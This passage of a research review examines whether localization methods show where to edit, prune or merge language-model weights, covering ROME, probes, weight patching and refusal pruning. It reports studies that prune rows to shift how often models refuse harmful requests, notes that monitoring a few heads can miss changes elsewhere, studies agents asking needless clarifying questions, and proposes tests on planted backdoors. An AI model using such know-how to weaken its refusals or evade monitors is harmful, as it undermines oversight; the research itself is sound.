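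The researchers also considered whether facts might be spread so widely that every edit reaches part of them. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and the tracing effect added only 0.2 percentage points. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a localization method that sets internal states to zero.

Writing a false fact may be too different from tracing a true one. The researchers therefore tested four other editing goals, each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The table shows the largest increase in explained variation from adding the tracing effect with any of these methods.

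| Goal of the edit | Largest addition from tracing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 0.2 |
| Produce the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 |
| Make the true answer less likely | 0.3 |
| Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 |
| Produce the true answer even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

Tracing was almost no help in making the true answer less likely, which is the goal closest to removing unwanted knowledge. It helped most with the last goal, which uses the same corrupted input as tracing but has little practical value.

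To explain why ROME works at layers with weak traces, the researchers point out that a transformer builds up information gradually in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute. They hypothesise that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They acknowledge that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which is a difficulty for this hypothesis because it suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

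The study shows that tracing an individual fact is a poor guide to which layer an engineer should edit to change it. Tracing was still useful for the broader choice of token position, since it pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works best.

Comparing whole layers instead of individual facts can give a different result, but not reliably. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that write by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with stronger traces were also the better ones to edit (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, this relationship did not hold, even though causal tracing, a gradient-based score and switching off MLPs all identified the same layers. Agreement among localization methods therefore does not guarantee that the layers they identify are good ones to edit.

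### A successful edit does not confirm the location

Researchers also often reason in the opposite direction. If editing a component changes the behaviour as expected, they conclude that they had found where the behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this reasoning on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a chat model with 1,024 attention heads.

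Wang and Veitch started from a steering method called inference-time intervention, which trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each attention head's output to distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their outputs by the average difference between their outputs for the two kinds of answer. Wang and Veitch compared these heads with 16 random sets of the same size. Steering the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which would usually count as strong evidence that the method had found the right location.

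However, the steering vectors come from the same activations as the probes. A head whose output barely separates truthful from untruthful answers will get a noisy steering vector, so the random heads may have done badly because they received worse interventions. A fair comparison would use the best possible intervention at every location.

Wang and Veitch approximated the best intervention by training. Each question comes with a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻. If π₀ is the probability that the original model gives to an answer and π the probability after training, the change in the model's preference is

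m = log [ (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ]

The training objective, IPO, moves m towards a target of 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the ratio of the truthful answer's probability to the untruthful one's should grow by a factor of about 2.7.

The training had to stay within the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch used a rank-one LoRA adapter in each layer and wrote its effect on the residual stream as

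⟨a, o⟩ · Σ W_h b_h, summed over the heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix that maps head h's output into the residual stream. The trained vector a determines how strong the change is for a given input, and the trained vectors b_h determine its direction. Setting b_h to zero for every head except the chosen ones limits the change to directions in which the chosen heads can write.

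Training all the heads made the answers almost perfectly truthful and informative. Training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well, but training 16 random heads often did too. Wang and Veitch then trained 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training the whole model, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

These edits were somewhat less local than they appear because the researchers restricted b but not a. The strength of an edit that writes through one head can still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to rank given answers. The evidence covers only one behaviour in one older model.

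Still, the experiment shows that a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour is located where the edit was made, even when editing random locations with the same method works less well. Researchers testing an edit or an adapter should optimise the matched random control as thoroughly as the intervention. Pruning largely avoids this problem because zeroing a weight leaves no strength or direction to tune. The result also matters for monitoring, since a developer who watched only the 16 selected heads could miss a change in truthfulness that came from elsewhere in the model.

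### Where a model looks up a fact and where it reads it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and argue that the kind of localization matters. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only a component's effect on the output. Guo and colleagues instead divide recall into a lookup stage, in which MLPs add a subject's properties to the residual stream, and an extraction stage, in which later components turn a property into an answer.

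In the two-weight chain, the earlier layer corresponds to lookup and the later one to extraction. Editing the extraction stage changes the answer but leaves the fact in h, where another route can reach it. A method that measures only effects on the output may favour extraction, because extraction acts on the answer directly. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly argues that a module's own weights may not implement an ability even if its activations are important for it.

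Guo and colleagues used a dataset that links each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. They trained probes to predict the sport from the model's internal state after each layer, and treated the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly as the lookup stage. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they corrupted individual paths through the model to find the components that directly affect the answer, then looked for the MLPs that act through those components.

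They then fine-tuned only the chosen components of three models with seven to nine billion weights each. The training taught each model the new answers while preserving other facts and its predictions for ordinary text. The lookup, tracing and random selections had the same number of trainable weights.

In the main test, the researchers assigned wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes. In a multiple-choice format not used in training, the lookup edits produced the new answer more often than edits at other locations, by more than 40%. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits at the traced components, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. After the traced edits, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers, which suggests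 that those edits had mainly changed the extraction stage.

The researchers also tried a form of pruning, in which they learned a mask that zeroed weights within each selection. When they zeroed the same number of weights in each, the lookup selection was again more robust.

These findings are compatible with *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. Guo and colleagues also found that editing traced components often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. However, they used a different method to find locations and measured whether edits survive new question formats and retraining. Location could make little difference to whether an edit works at first but still affect how long it lasts.

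However, the retraining result comes from one task. On CounterFact, the forgotten facts did not return no matter where the researchers had edited. In another task, they changed the sport of all athletes in one sport, for example from basketball to golf, and most choices of where to edit worked about equally well. The researchers also had no reference model that had never known the facts, so the 20% recovery does not show how much knowledge the lookup edits removed. Finding the lookup stage took manual analysis for each dataset, and it is unclear what would count as lookup for a disposition such as agreeing too readily.

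### Training inside a located band

Locating a decision precisely may still not show which layers to train. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. Each agent received a short request, such as sending the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items, and had to either act or ask a clarifying question. The unwanted behaviour was asking when only one item fitted the request. The study screened 13 model families and kept the five that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when the request was clear.

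They trained a probe to predict the decision from the internal state at the last token of the prompt, then moved that state along the probe's direction. At the best layer, this turned 72 to 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions in all five families. Random directions changed at most one decision in 74, but the researchers tested them only at a milder dose. At that dose, the probe's direction changed 12 to 20% of decisions in four families and 75% in Phi-4, so the contrast at equal doses is smaller but still clear.

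The same experiments show that a probe can find information that the behaviour does not depend on. In four families, the internal state contained a clear sign that the request was unambiguous, but the model still asked a question. In the two families where the researchers manipulated this sign, strengthening it stopped at most one question in 74. An engineer who relied on the probe alone might have tried to improve how well the model recognised ambiguity, which was already working.

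For each model, Zavattari and colleagues then trained two LoRA adapters on the same corrected examples. One could change only a band of layers around the located site, and the other could change all layers. An automatic overseer watched some of the agent's decisions and intervened when it saw a mistake. To pass, a model had to meet four criteria:

- at least halve the number of interventions
- at least halve the combined cost of watching and intervening
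- lose no more than 10 of about 100 justified questions
- lose no more than five points on a general test

| Model | Depth of the best steering site | Band only: runs passed | All layers: runs passed | Main reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: lost 11 to 14 justified questions |
| Gemma-2-2B | 81% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Band: never asked |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: lost 12 to 15 justified questions |
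| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Band: lost 51 to 92 justified questions |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 55% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Band: cost fell too little in two runs |

On the models other than Qwen, nine of ten runs passed when training covered all layers, and one passed when it covered only the band. The Phi-4 result makes the band look worse than it was, because the model asked few unnecessary questions to begin with and a handful of decisions had a large effect on the percentages. Training the band still cut Phi-4's total failures by 61 to 91%.

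The researchers tried to predict where band training would work, recording each prediction before they saw the outcome. They first used a "style" direction, found by comparing the model's internal states under a prompt to always ask and a prompt to never ask. The cosine between this direction and the probe's direction was 0.12 in Qwen, where the band worked, and 0.52 in Gemma, where it failed. In OLMo the cosine was only 0.07, so by this rule the band should have worked, but it failed.

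They then proposed that bands near the middle of a model lose too many justified questions. Both rules correctly predicted failure in Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the cosine rule predicted a full pass and the depth rule predicted too many lost questions. Both were wrong, because in the first run Phi-4 kept enough justified questions but reduced the cost by only 28%. The researchers had decided in advance when to stop and did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

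The width of the band may explain some of the failures. In Gemma, an adapter on three layers could not learn the corrections, and adapters on 8 to 12 layers learned never to ask. The model learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when the adapter covered 18 of the 26 layers. In Qwen, 8 of the 36 layers were enough. A narrow band can therefore be in a suitable place but lack the capacity to learn when a correction applies. The main comparison was between the band and all layers, so it also doesn't show whether an equally wide band elsewhere in Qwen would have passed.

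### The best region depends on the goal

Another way to choose a region is to train several and compare the results. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, trained adapters on an early, middle or late quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, or on all of them. They taught the model five kinds of material and measured how well it learned them, applied them to new cases and withheld them where they did not apply. The table gives percentage accuracy for the region with the best overall balance, then for training all layers.

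| Material | Region | Learned: region / all layers | Applied to new cases: region / all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Early | 97.2 / 99.7 | 40.6 / 84.9 |
| New facts | Late | 52.1 / 89.6 | 63.1 / 82.0 |
| Rules of behaviour | Middle | 88.0 / 94.0 | 90.4 / 94.2 |
| Causal rules | Middle | 98.5 / 100.0 | 68.0 / 80.2 |
| Procedures | Middle | 75.6 / 82.7 | 62.4 / 68.7 |

Training all layers did better on both measures throughout, but it could also make the model use the new material where it shouldn't. The model correctly left out a new word in 68.0% of cases after early-layer training, compared with 39.7% after training all layers.

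The best layers to train also depended on the measure. For rules of behaviour, training late layers taught the action slightly better than training middle layers (93.1% against 88.0%), but training middle layers was much better at teaching models to withhold the action where the rule did not apply (85.8% against 64.2%). A similar difference could explain why some of the agents learned to act but stopped asking justified questions, although the two studies used different tasks.

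New facts were easiest to add in late layers, whereas ROME usually edits early or middle ones. The studies used different models and facts, so the contrast is only suggestive. But it fits the view that the best place to edit depends on the editing method as well as the content of the edit.

Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiments on four other models. Of their five main patterns, three appeared in all five models and two in four. The patterns largely persisted when the researchers equalised the number of trainable weights. But differences between models accounted for 34.2% of the variation in the results, and the kind of material for 25.0%, which is a reason to be cautious about transferring a location from one model to another. All the experiments taught models something new, so they provide only indirect evidence about where to remove a behaviour.

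### The units that a score ranks

A localization score may also fail because the units it ranks are unsuitable for editing. Engineers usually score ready-made units such as layers, heads or single weights, but they can also divide a weight matrix into rank-one components. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) compares several ways to do this. An existing method, VPD, learns the components mainly from the weights and the model's final output. The paper's own method, ASPD, also ties each component to a feature of the model's internal states.

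For each target, Cao and colleagues chose a feature from a separately trained sparse autoencoder. They used attribution patching, a fast estimate of each component's effect, to find the components that most affected this feature, and deleted them from the matrix. They scored the deletion by dividing the change in the target feature by the change in the other features, then divided this score by the score for deleting an equal number of random components. A final ratio of 1 means that deleting the chosen components was no more selective than deleting random ones.

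| Method | Target | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | One feature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD | Up to 50 features | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| ASPD | One feature | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| ASPD | Up to 50 features | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |

The researchers chose components the same way for both methods, so the results must differ because the methods divided the matrix differently. An engineer using VPD could have followed a standard localization procedure and done no better than deleting components at random.

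The ratios exaggerate ASPD's advantage, however. Before they were divided by the random result, the scores for one feature in Qwen were 0.053 for ASPD and 0.020 for VPD, so ASPD's score was less than three times as high. Much of the larger gap between the ratios arises because the random deletions were less selective with ASPD's components. The experiment also covered only one matrix in each model, and it did not test whether the internal features it changed were linked to any unwanted behaviour.

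### The inferences that survive

As with pruning, disturbing a component can show that a behaviour depends on it on the tested prompts, but not that the component stores the behaviour. If a comparable disturbance elsewhere has no effect, an engineer can reasonably infer that the same kind of intervention at that component will affect the behaviour again. A probe's accuracy alone does not support that inference, because the agents had information about ambiguity that they did not use.

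Edits at other locations may work just as well as edits at the one found. Editing any one of five random heads was enough to make Alpaca truthful, and ROME succeeds at many layers. A failed edit does not prove that the location was wrong, since the adapter may have been too narrow.

Localization is most useful for an edit when it separates the stages of a computation and the engineer knows which stage to change. The athlete experiments support this for facts, mainly in terms of how durable the edit is. For choosing the exact layer, the evidence supports trying several and measuring the results. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) finds a similar pattern in activation steering. Localization scores added little to predictions of how a model would respond to steering, and the response to a small trial dose was the best predictor. Small trial edits might also predict how a model responds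 to larger weight edits, but this would need its own test.

Sometimes there is no right place in the weights to edit. Before they studied unnecessary questions, Zavattari and colleagues noticed that in 45 to 67% of episodes, three models asked a question again after receiving the answer. The software that ran the agents had left the agent's question out of the next prompt. When the researchers put the question back, the fault disappeared in the two models they retested.

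## Whether a location found for one intervention serves another

Finding the weights a behaviour depends on can take hundreds of examples or long manual analysis, so an engineer who has done this work for pruning would like to reuse the result for editing or merging. A localization signal is native to the intervention researchers derived it for, and borrowed when used for another.

### A measure of transfer

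To test a borrowed signal, an engineer can run the same intervention on three copies of a model: at the locations that the borrowed signal selects, at those that the native signal selects, and at random locations. If each term is the reduction in the unwanted behaviour, then

transfer = (borrowed − random) / (native − random)

Suppose the reductions are 35 percentage points for the borrowed locations, 10 for the random ones and 60 for the native ones. Transfer is then 25/50 = 0.5, so the borrowed signal gives half the native signal's advantage over chance. A value of 1 means the borrowed signal works as well as the native one, 0 means it works no better than chance, and a negative value means it works worse than chance. This report uses the ratio only to make the question precise. It is not an established measure, and none of the studies discussed below reports it.

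All three reductions must be measured at equal collateral damage. Suppose the intervention at the borrowed locations reduces the behaviour by 55 points but lowers a general exam score by six points, while at the native locations it lowers the score by only two. The engineer should weaken the borrowed version until it also lowers the score by two points, then use the remaining reduction in behaviour. Weakening means zeroing fewer weights in pruning and choosing a smaller λ in merging. The damage score should include harmless requests that resemble the target, since general exams missed much of the damage in the pruning experiments.

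The random locations also need to be tested with the best available intervention, as Wang and Veitch's experiments showed. If better training raised the reduction at the random locations in the example from 10 points to 30, transfer would fall from 0.5 to 0.17.

The ratio becomes unreliable when the native signal hardly does better than random selection. If the native reduction is 12 points and the random one is 10, a one-point error in the borrowed reduction changes transfer by 0.5. ROME is close to this case because it can write a new fact at almost any layer.

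### Nine combinations

Three signals and three interventions give nine combinations. In three of these, the signal is used with the intervention it was developed for, so transfer is 1 by definition. Transfer in each of the other six has to be measured by experiment.

| Signal | Used for pruning | Used for editing | Used for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning: effect of zeroing each weight | Native | Rewrite only the weights that pruning would zero | Subtract the task vector only at those weights |
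| Editing: components where edits work best | Zero weights only in those components | Native | Subtract the task vector only in those components |
| Merging: effect of subtracting each part of a task vector | Zero the weights where subtraction has most effect | Rewrite only those weights | Native |

For one model and one behaviour, the full test takes nine runs, plus a random control for each of the three interventions. Researchers would have to repeat every run and control at several strengths to match the damage across them.

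Reusing a location is difficult in practice because the signals rank different units. B-TAP selects single weights scattered across the model, whereas ROME changes a whole matrix. An engineer could add up the pruning scores in each matrix, but the total may be of little help in choosing where to edit if the important weights are spread thinly.

A conversion of this kind can fail even within pruning. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, adapted Wanda, which scores single weights, to score whole rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number of the matrix's output. When they zeroed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity on ordinary text rose to about 360,000. When they chose the rows by integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, perplexity was 98. Wanda's ranking was almost identical whether they computed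 it from 8 text samples or 128, so checking its consistency would not have revealed the problem.

### Deleting, redirecting and combining

The estimate behind B-TAP's scores can be extended to all three interventions. If g is the gradient of the loss on an unwanted answer for one weight, a small change Δ to the weight raises the loss by about Δ·g. Pruning changes a weight W by −W. An edit that follows the gradient changes it by αg, where α sets the strength. Subtracting a task vector changes it by −λτ, where τ is now the task vector's value at that weight. The estimated increases in the loss are therefore

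- pruning: −W·g
- editing: α·g²
- merging: −λτ·g

All three estimates contain g, which is the main reason to expect that a location found for one intervention will serve another. If the unwanted answer is insensitive to a weight, a small change to that weight has little effect on the answer, whichever method makes the change. But the other factor differs between the estimates, so they can rank weights differently. The table applies the estimates to three invented weights, with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.

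| Weight | W | g | τ | Pruning | Editing | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.01 | +0.080 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.6 | 0.02 | +0.030 | +0.180 | +0.012 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.060 | +0.020 | +0.040 |

Weight A is the best one to prune, weight B is the best one to edit, and weight C is the best place to subtract the task vector. Pruning weight C would make the unwanted answer more likely.

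A location found for one intervention may not serve another, because the interventions change the model in different ways. Pruning can only delete a contribution that the model already makes, while an edit can build a correction from weights that currently contribute nothing. Merging can only act where training changed the weights, and another training run might have changed different ones. A component may also just pass on information from elsewhere in the model. Deleting it can then stop a behaviour, but copying it into another model will not supply the missing information.

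### Deleting a component and transplanting it

*Weight Patching* provides evidence of this last difference, although it studies instruction following, a useful capability, rather than an unwanted behaviour. The method copies weights from a version of the model trained to follow instructions into the base model, one attention head or neuron at a time.

To score each copy, the researchers first find a direction that represents the instruction. They average the difference between the trained model's internal states with and without the instruction in the prompt. F then measures how similar a model's state is to this direction, and the score of a component is

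score = (F after copying − F of the base model) / (F of the trained model − F of the base model)

If F is 0.2 in the base model and 0.7 in the trained model, and copying a neuron raises F to 0.25, the neuron's score is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1.

Scoring every neuron this way in Llama-2-13B takes about 20 days, so the researchers also estimate the score by multiplying each weight difference by a gradient, the product τ·g from the merging estimate above. The estimate takes 28 seconds, but only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons are also in the exact method's top 1,000, compared with 80% in a model with three billion weights. Rankings based on such estimates can therefore be wrong about many individual neurons.

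The researchers compared weight patching with activation patching, a relative of causal tracing. In activation patching, they copied a component's activation from the trained model into the base model without changing the weights. On a task that required answers in capital letters, activation patching gave high scores to attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching gave them mostly to neurons in earlier layers. The two sets of high-scoring components had limited overlap.

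Activation patching found heads that were good targets for deletion but poor ones for transplanting. Disabling a few of them sharply reduced the trained model's performance, but copying them into the base model recovered little of the ability. Disabling neurons with high weight-patching scores also damaged the ability, and copying those neurons restored much more of it than copying the heads did. The researchers conclude that the heads collect and route information that earlier neurons supply.

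A signal from one intervention can still lead indirectly to locations useful for another. The researchers traced which earlier neurons feed into the 20 heads that scored highest in activation patching. On average, about 35% of the neurons they found for each head matched those found directly by weight patching. Chance would produce almost no overlap, because even the smallest model has about 229,000 neurons and the researchers kept only 200 for each head. Tracing back from a location found for deletion may therefore be more useful than reusing that location unchanged.

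### Component scores as a guide to merging

*Weight Patching* also uses its scores to merge expert models for code, mathematics and instructions, all trained from Llama-2-13B. Each head or neuron receives its own mixture of the experts' weight changes. Suppose three experts have scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2 for a neuron. The method treats the negative score as zero and divides the others by their sum, so the experts contribute 75%, 25% and 0% of their changes to that neuron. If no expert has a positive score, all contribute equally.

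The table gives average results on six tests, then on five, leaving out IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about matters such as format. In each case it shows the best of the earlier methods, which are task arithmetic, TIES, two versions of DARE, and WIDEN.

| Experts merged | Plain average, six tests | Best earlier method, six tests | Component scores, six tests | Best earlier method, without IFEval | Component scores, without IFEval |
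|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 34.05 | 34.53 | 37.75 | 34.78 | 34.51 |
| Code and mathematics | 29.79 | 33.74 | 33.16 | 35.74 | 34.92 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 34.61 | 36.74 | 37.65 | 37.92 | 37.61 |
| All three | 33.41 | 36.99 | 37.79 | 38.10 | 36.91 |

Component scores gave the best six-test average in three of the four cases, but the lead came entirely from IFEval. On the other five tests, at least one earlier method did better every time. The researchers had developed their score on tasks from IFEval, so an advantage was most likely to appear there. The merged code and instruction model also scored 53.97 on IFEval, well above the instruction expert's 35.51, so preserving that expert's most important weights cannot fully explain the gain.

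These results don't measure transfer between interventions. Copying one component's trained weights into the base model is the same as adding that component's part of the task vector, so the weight-patching score already comes close to measuring the effect of merging directly. A test of transfer would also need merges guided by activation-patching scores and by randomly shuffled scores, which this comparison lacks.

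### One gradient for pruning and editing

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) used a single kind of gradient both to prune and to edit Qwen3-14B. They temporarily added weight changes to a copy of the model, called the Reader, and trained it to describe in a sentence the new fact or behaviour each change had taught. The Reader is still unreliable. With 100 attempts for each unseen weight change, it produced at least one correct description for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

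The Reader can also score a description that someone else wrote. The researchers wrote a description saying that an update had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests and still answer harmless ones. They then computed the gradient of the Reader's loss on this description. Because the Reader began as a copy of the original model, each number in the gradient corresponds to one of the original model's weights.

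For pruning, Chen and colleagues scored about 2.1 million rows and kept the 50,000 whose gradients were most specific to the description. They multiplied each row's weights by the gradient, summed the products, and zeroed the rows with the most negative totals. Zeroing 0.5% of all rows raised the refusal rate on 1,253 harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they used a description of a model that had become more willing to comply, the rate fell to 55.4%.

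The researchers compared this selection with random rows and three existing methods, including Wanda, zeroing the same number of rows each time. Most of these alternatives did not move refusal in opposite directions for the two goals, and Wanda and one other method produced a lot of garbled text. Gradients from the original model did not separate the two goals either, so training the Reader seems to have helped.

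The researchers did not measure how the models pruned using the Reader's gradients responded to harmless prompts, so part of the increase in refusals could be general caution. They also counted refusals by looking for fixed phrases, which can count a harmful answer with a warning as a refusal.

It is also puzzling that pruning increased refusal, which the first-order estimate does not explain. If the products in a row add up to −0.2, zeroing the row should raise the loss on the description by about 0.2, making the description less likely, whereas the researchers' edits subtract a multiple of the gradient, which should make it more likely.

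Using a description of careful mathematical reasoning, the researchers changed 0.1% of the rows, and the model's answers then contained about twice as many expressions of backtracking. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 82.8% to 83.0%, a difference of one problem. Edits for tool use raised the overall score on the BFCL benchmark from 41.69% to 44.60%, compared with 42.75% for putting the description in the system prompt instead.

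Only the pruning experiment concerns unwanted behaviour; the edits concern capabilities. The researchers chose rows for editing by the size of the gradient, rather than by the products they had used for pruning, and did not compare these edits with edits to random rows. To measure transfer, they would have to edit refusal at the rows chosen for pruning, at rows chosen for editing and at random rows.

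### The same score used from opposite ends

The same score can be useful for two interventions even when one needs the highest-scoring weights and the other needs the lowest. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* uses a measure of sensitivity to decide which weights to train when making a task vector. For each weight, it averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's answers over many examples. A low value means that small changes to the weight barely affect the answers.

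The researchers set to zero the 10% of weights with the lowest sensitivity on one classification task, and the models kept almost all their accuracy on that task and on the others. They then made task vectors by training only low-sensitivity weights. A small weight change alters the output on another task by roughly the change times the gradient, so it has little effect where the gradient is close to zero. The researchers report that these sparse task vectors worked better than existing ones for both adding and subtracting tasks.

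This evidence is about capabilities, and it doesn't mean that pruning the same weights is a good way to remove a behaviour. Zeroing them barely changed what the models could do, which is why they were suitable for training. An engineer who pruned them to remove an unwanted behaviour would probably reduce it very little.

Information about where changes are harmless may transfer between interventions more easily than information about which weights a behaviour depends on. AlphaEdit and B-TAP both use the first kind to limit damage. An engineer might therefore reuse a list of weights to leave alone while choosing new targets for each intervention.

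Koltcov and colleagues place the neurons of their small mathematics model on a single scale of importance. Pruning for compression removes the least important neurons, and editing changes the most important ones. Their AI agent removed 12.5 to 15% of the neurons and lowered BLEU, a measure of textual overlap, by at most 0.01 on average. In separate editing runs, it changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and multiplied BLEU on one class of equations by 1.8 to 2.5.

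This gain, too, came from notation and not from more correct solutions. Before the edits, the model solved 92% of the development problems in this class correctly. A score that depends on notation could also distort a test of transfer. If edits at native and borrowed locations both changed only the notation, transfer could be close to 1 even though neither edit had improved the mathematics.

In another of their experiments, on classifying emotions in short texts, the agent's edits raised macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores over the seven classes, from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. A standard statistical procedure then wrote a classifier into rows that the agent had chosen and reached 0.424, so the location also worked with a different way of computing the edit. This would count as transfer only if the same procedure did worse in random rows. Like the equation experiments, this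 one concerns a capability.

### Little overlap does not rule out transfer

Although comparing lists of locations would be quicker than running every combination, overlap between the lists can be a poor guide to whether a location found for one intervention serves another. Eswar and colleagues demonstrate this for harmful compliance. They call their method refusal editing, but it only sets rows to zero, so this report counts it as pruning.

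They started from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. For each request, they compared the model's scores for words that typically open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with its scores for words that typically open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They then estimated how much each row contributed to compliance, and looked for rows that contributed more on harmful requests than on the matching harmless ones. They used a penalty to protect rows that mattered for predicting ordinary text.

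One of their methods for estimating contributions was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which assigns credit for an output backwards through the layers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused harmful requests after pruning based on LRP. In the random control, the researchers zeroed the same number of rows in each layer.

| Subject | Rows zeroed | Refusal, rows chosen by LRP | Refusal, random rows |
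|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows clearly mattered. The unpruned model refused 48.8% of the hate requests, so random pruning made it refuse less often and pruning with LRP made it refuse more often. However, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for hate and crime. Refusals of harmless requests that merely look suspicious rose from 30% to between 57 and 88%. At the 10% level, mathematical accuracy fell to zero.

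Integrated gradients also increased refusal, but the two methods shared only 3 to 6% of their top-ranked rows. When many different sets of rows can produce the same effect, a signal can select almost none of the native locations and still work well. Low overlap between a pruning signal and an editing signal is therefore a poor guide to whether locations found for one intervention will work for the other.

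The better method also depended on the model. Integrated gradients gave higher refusal in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but the methods were evenly matched on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A transfer value measured on one model may therefore not apply to another.

### Which combinations have evidence

The athlete experiments of Guo and colleagues come closest to directly testing transfer on stored information. Both editing and pruning were more robust inside the lookup components. But the researchers still had to learn which weights to zero there, so locating the components only narrowed the search for places to prune.

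The table adds this result to the others. It leaves out Chen and colleagues, whose gradient was derived to describe weight changes, so neither of its two uses is the one it was derived for.

| Signal derived for | Used for pruning | Used for editing | Used for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Native: more refusal of harmful requests (Eswar and colleagues; unwanted behaviour) | Opposite ends of one importance scale, with no test of transfer (Koltcov and colleagues; capabilities) | Weights that are safe to prune were suitable for training task vectors (*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning*; capabilities) |
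| Editing | More robust pruning inside lookup components (Guo and colleagues; facts) | Native: more durable edits in lookup components (Guo and colleagues; facts) | No test |
| Merging | Disabling high-scoring neurons damaged instruction following (*Weight Patching*; capabilities) | No test | Native: gains on IFEval only (*Weight Patching*; capabilities) |

No result for any of the six borrowed combinations compares borrowed, native and random locations at equal damage. The evidence for merging concerns only capabilities, and the results for low-sensitivity weights suggest that removing a behaviour may need different locations from adding a skill.

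A planted backdoor would be a practical target for the full test. Researchers would know the trigger and could keep the original model as a reference for judging whether the behaviour was removed or only suppressed. The fine-tuning that plants the backdoor should also teach a useful skill. Otherwise, subtracting the whole task vector would restore the original model, and the choice of location would not matter.

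NEEDLE could supply the edit, but pruning has a weaker record against backdoors. Researchers would first have to show that pruning at native locations works better than pruning at random ones, because otherwise the transfer ratio for pruning would not be meaningful.
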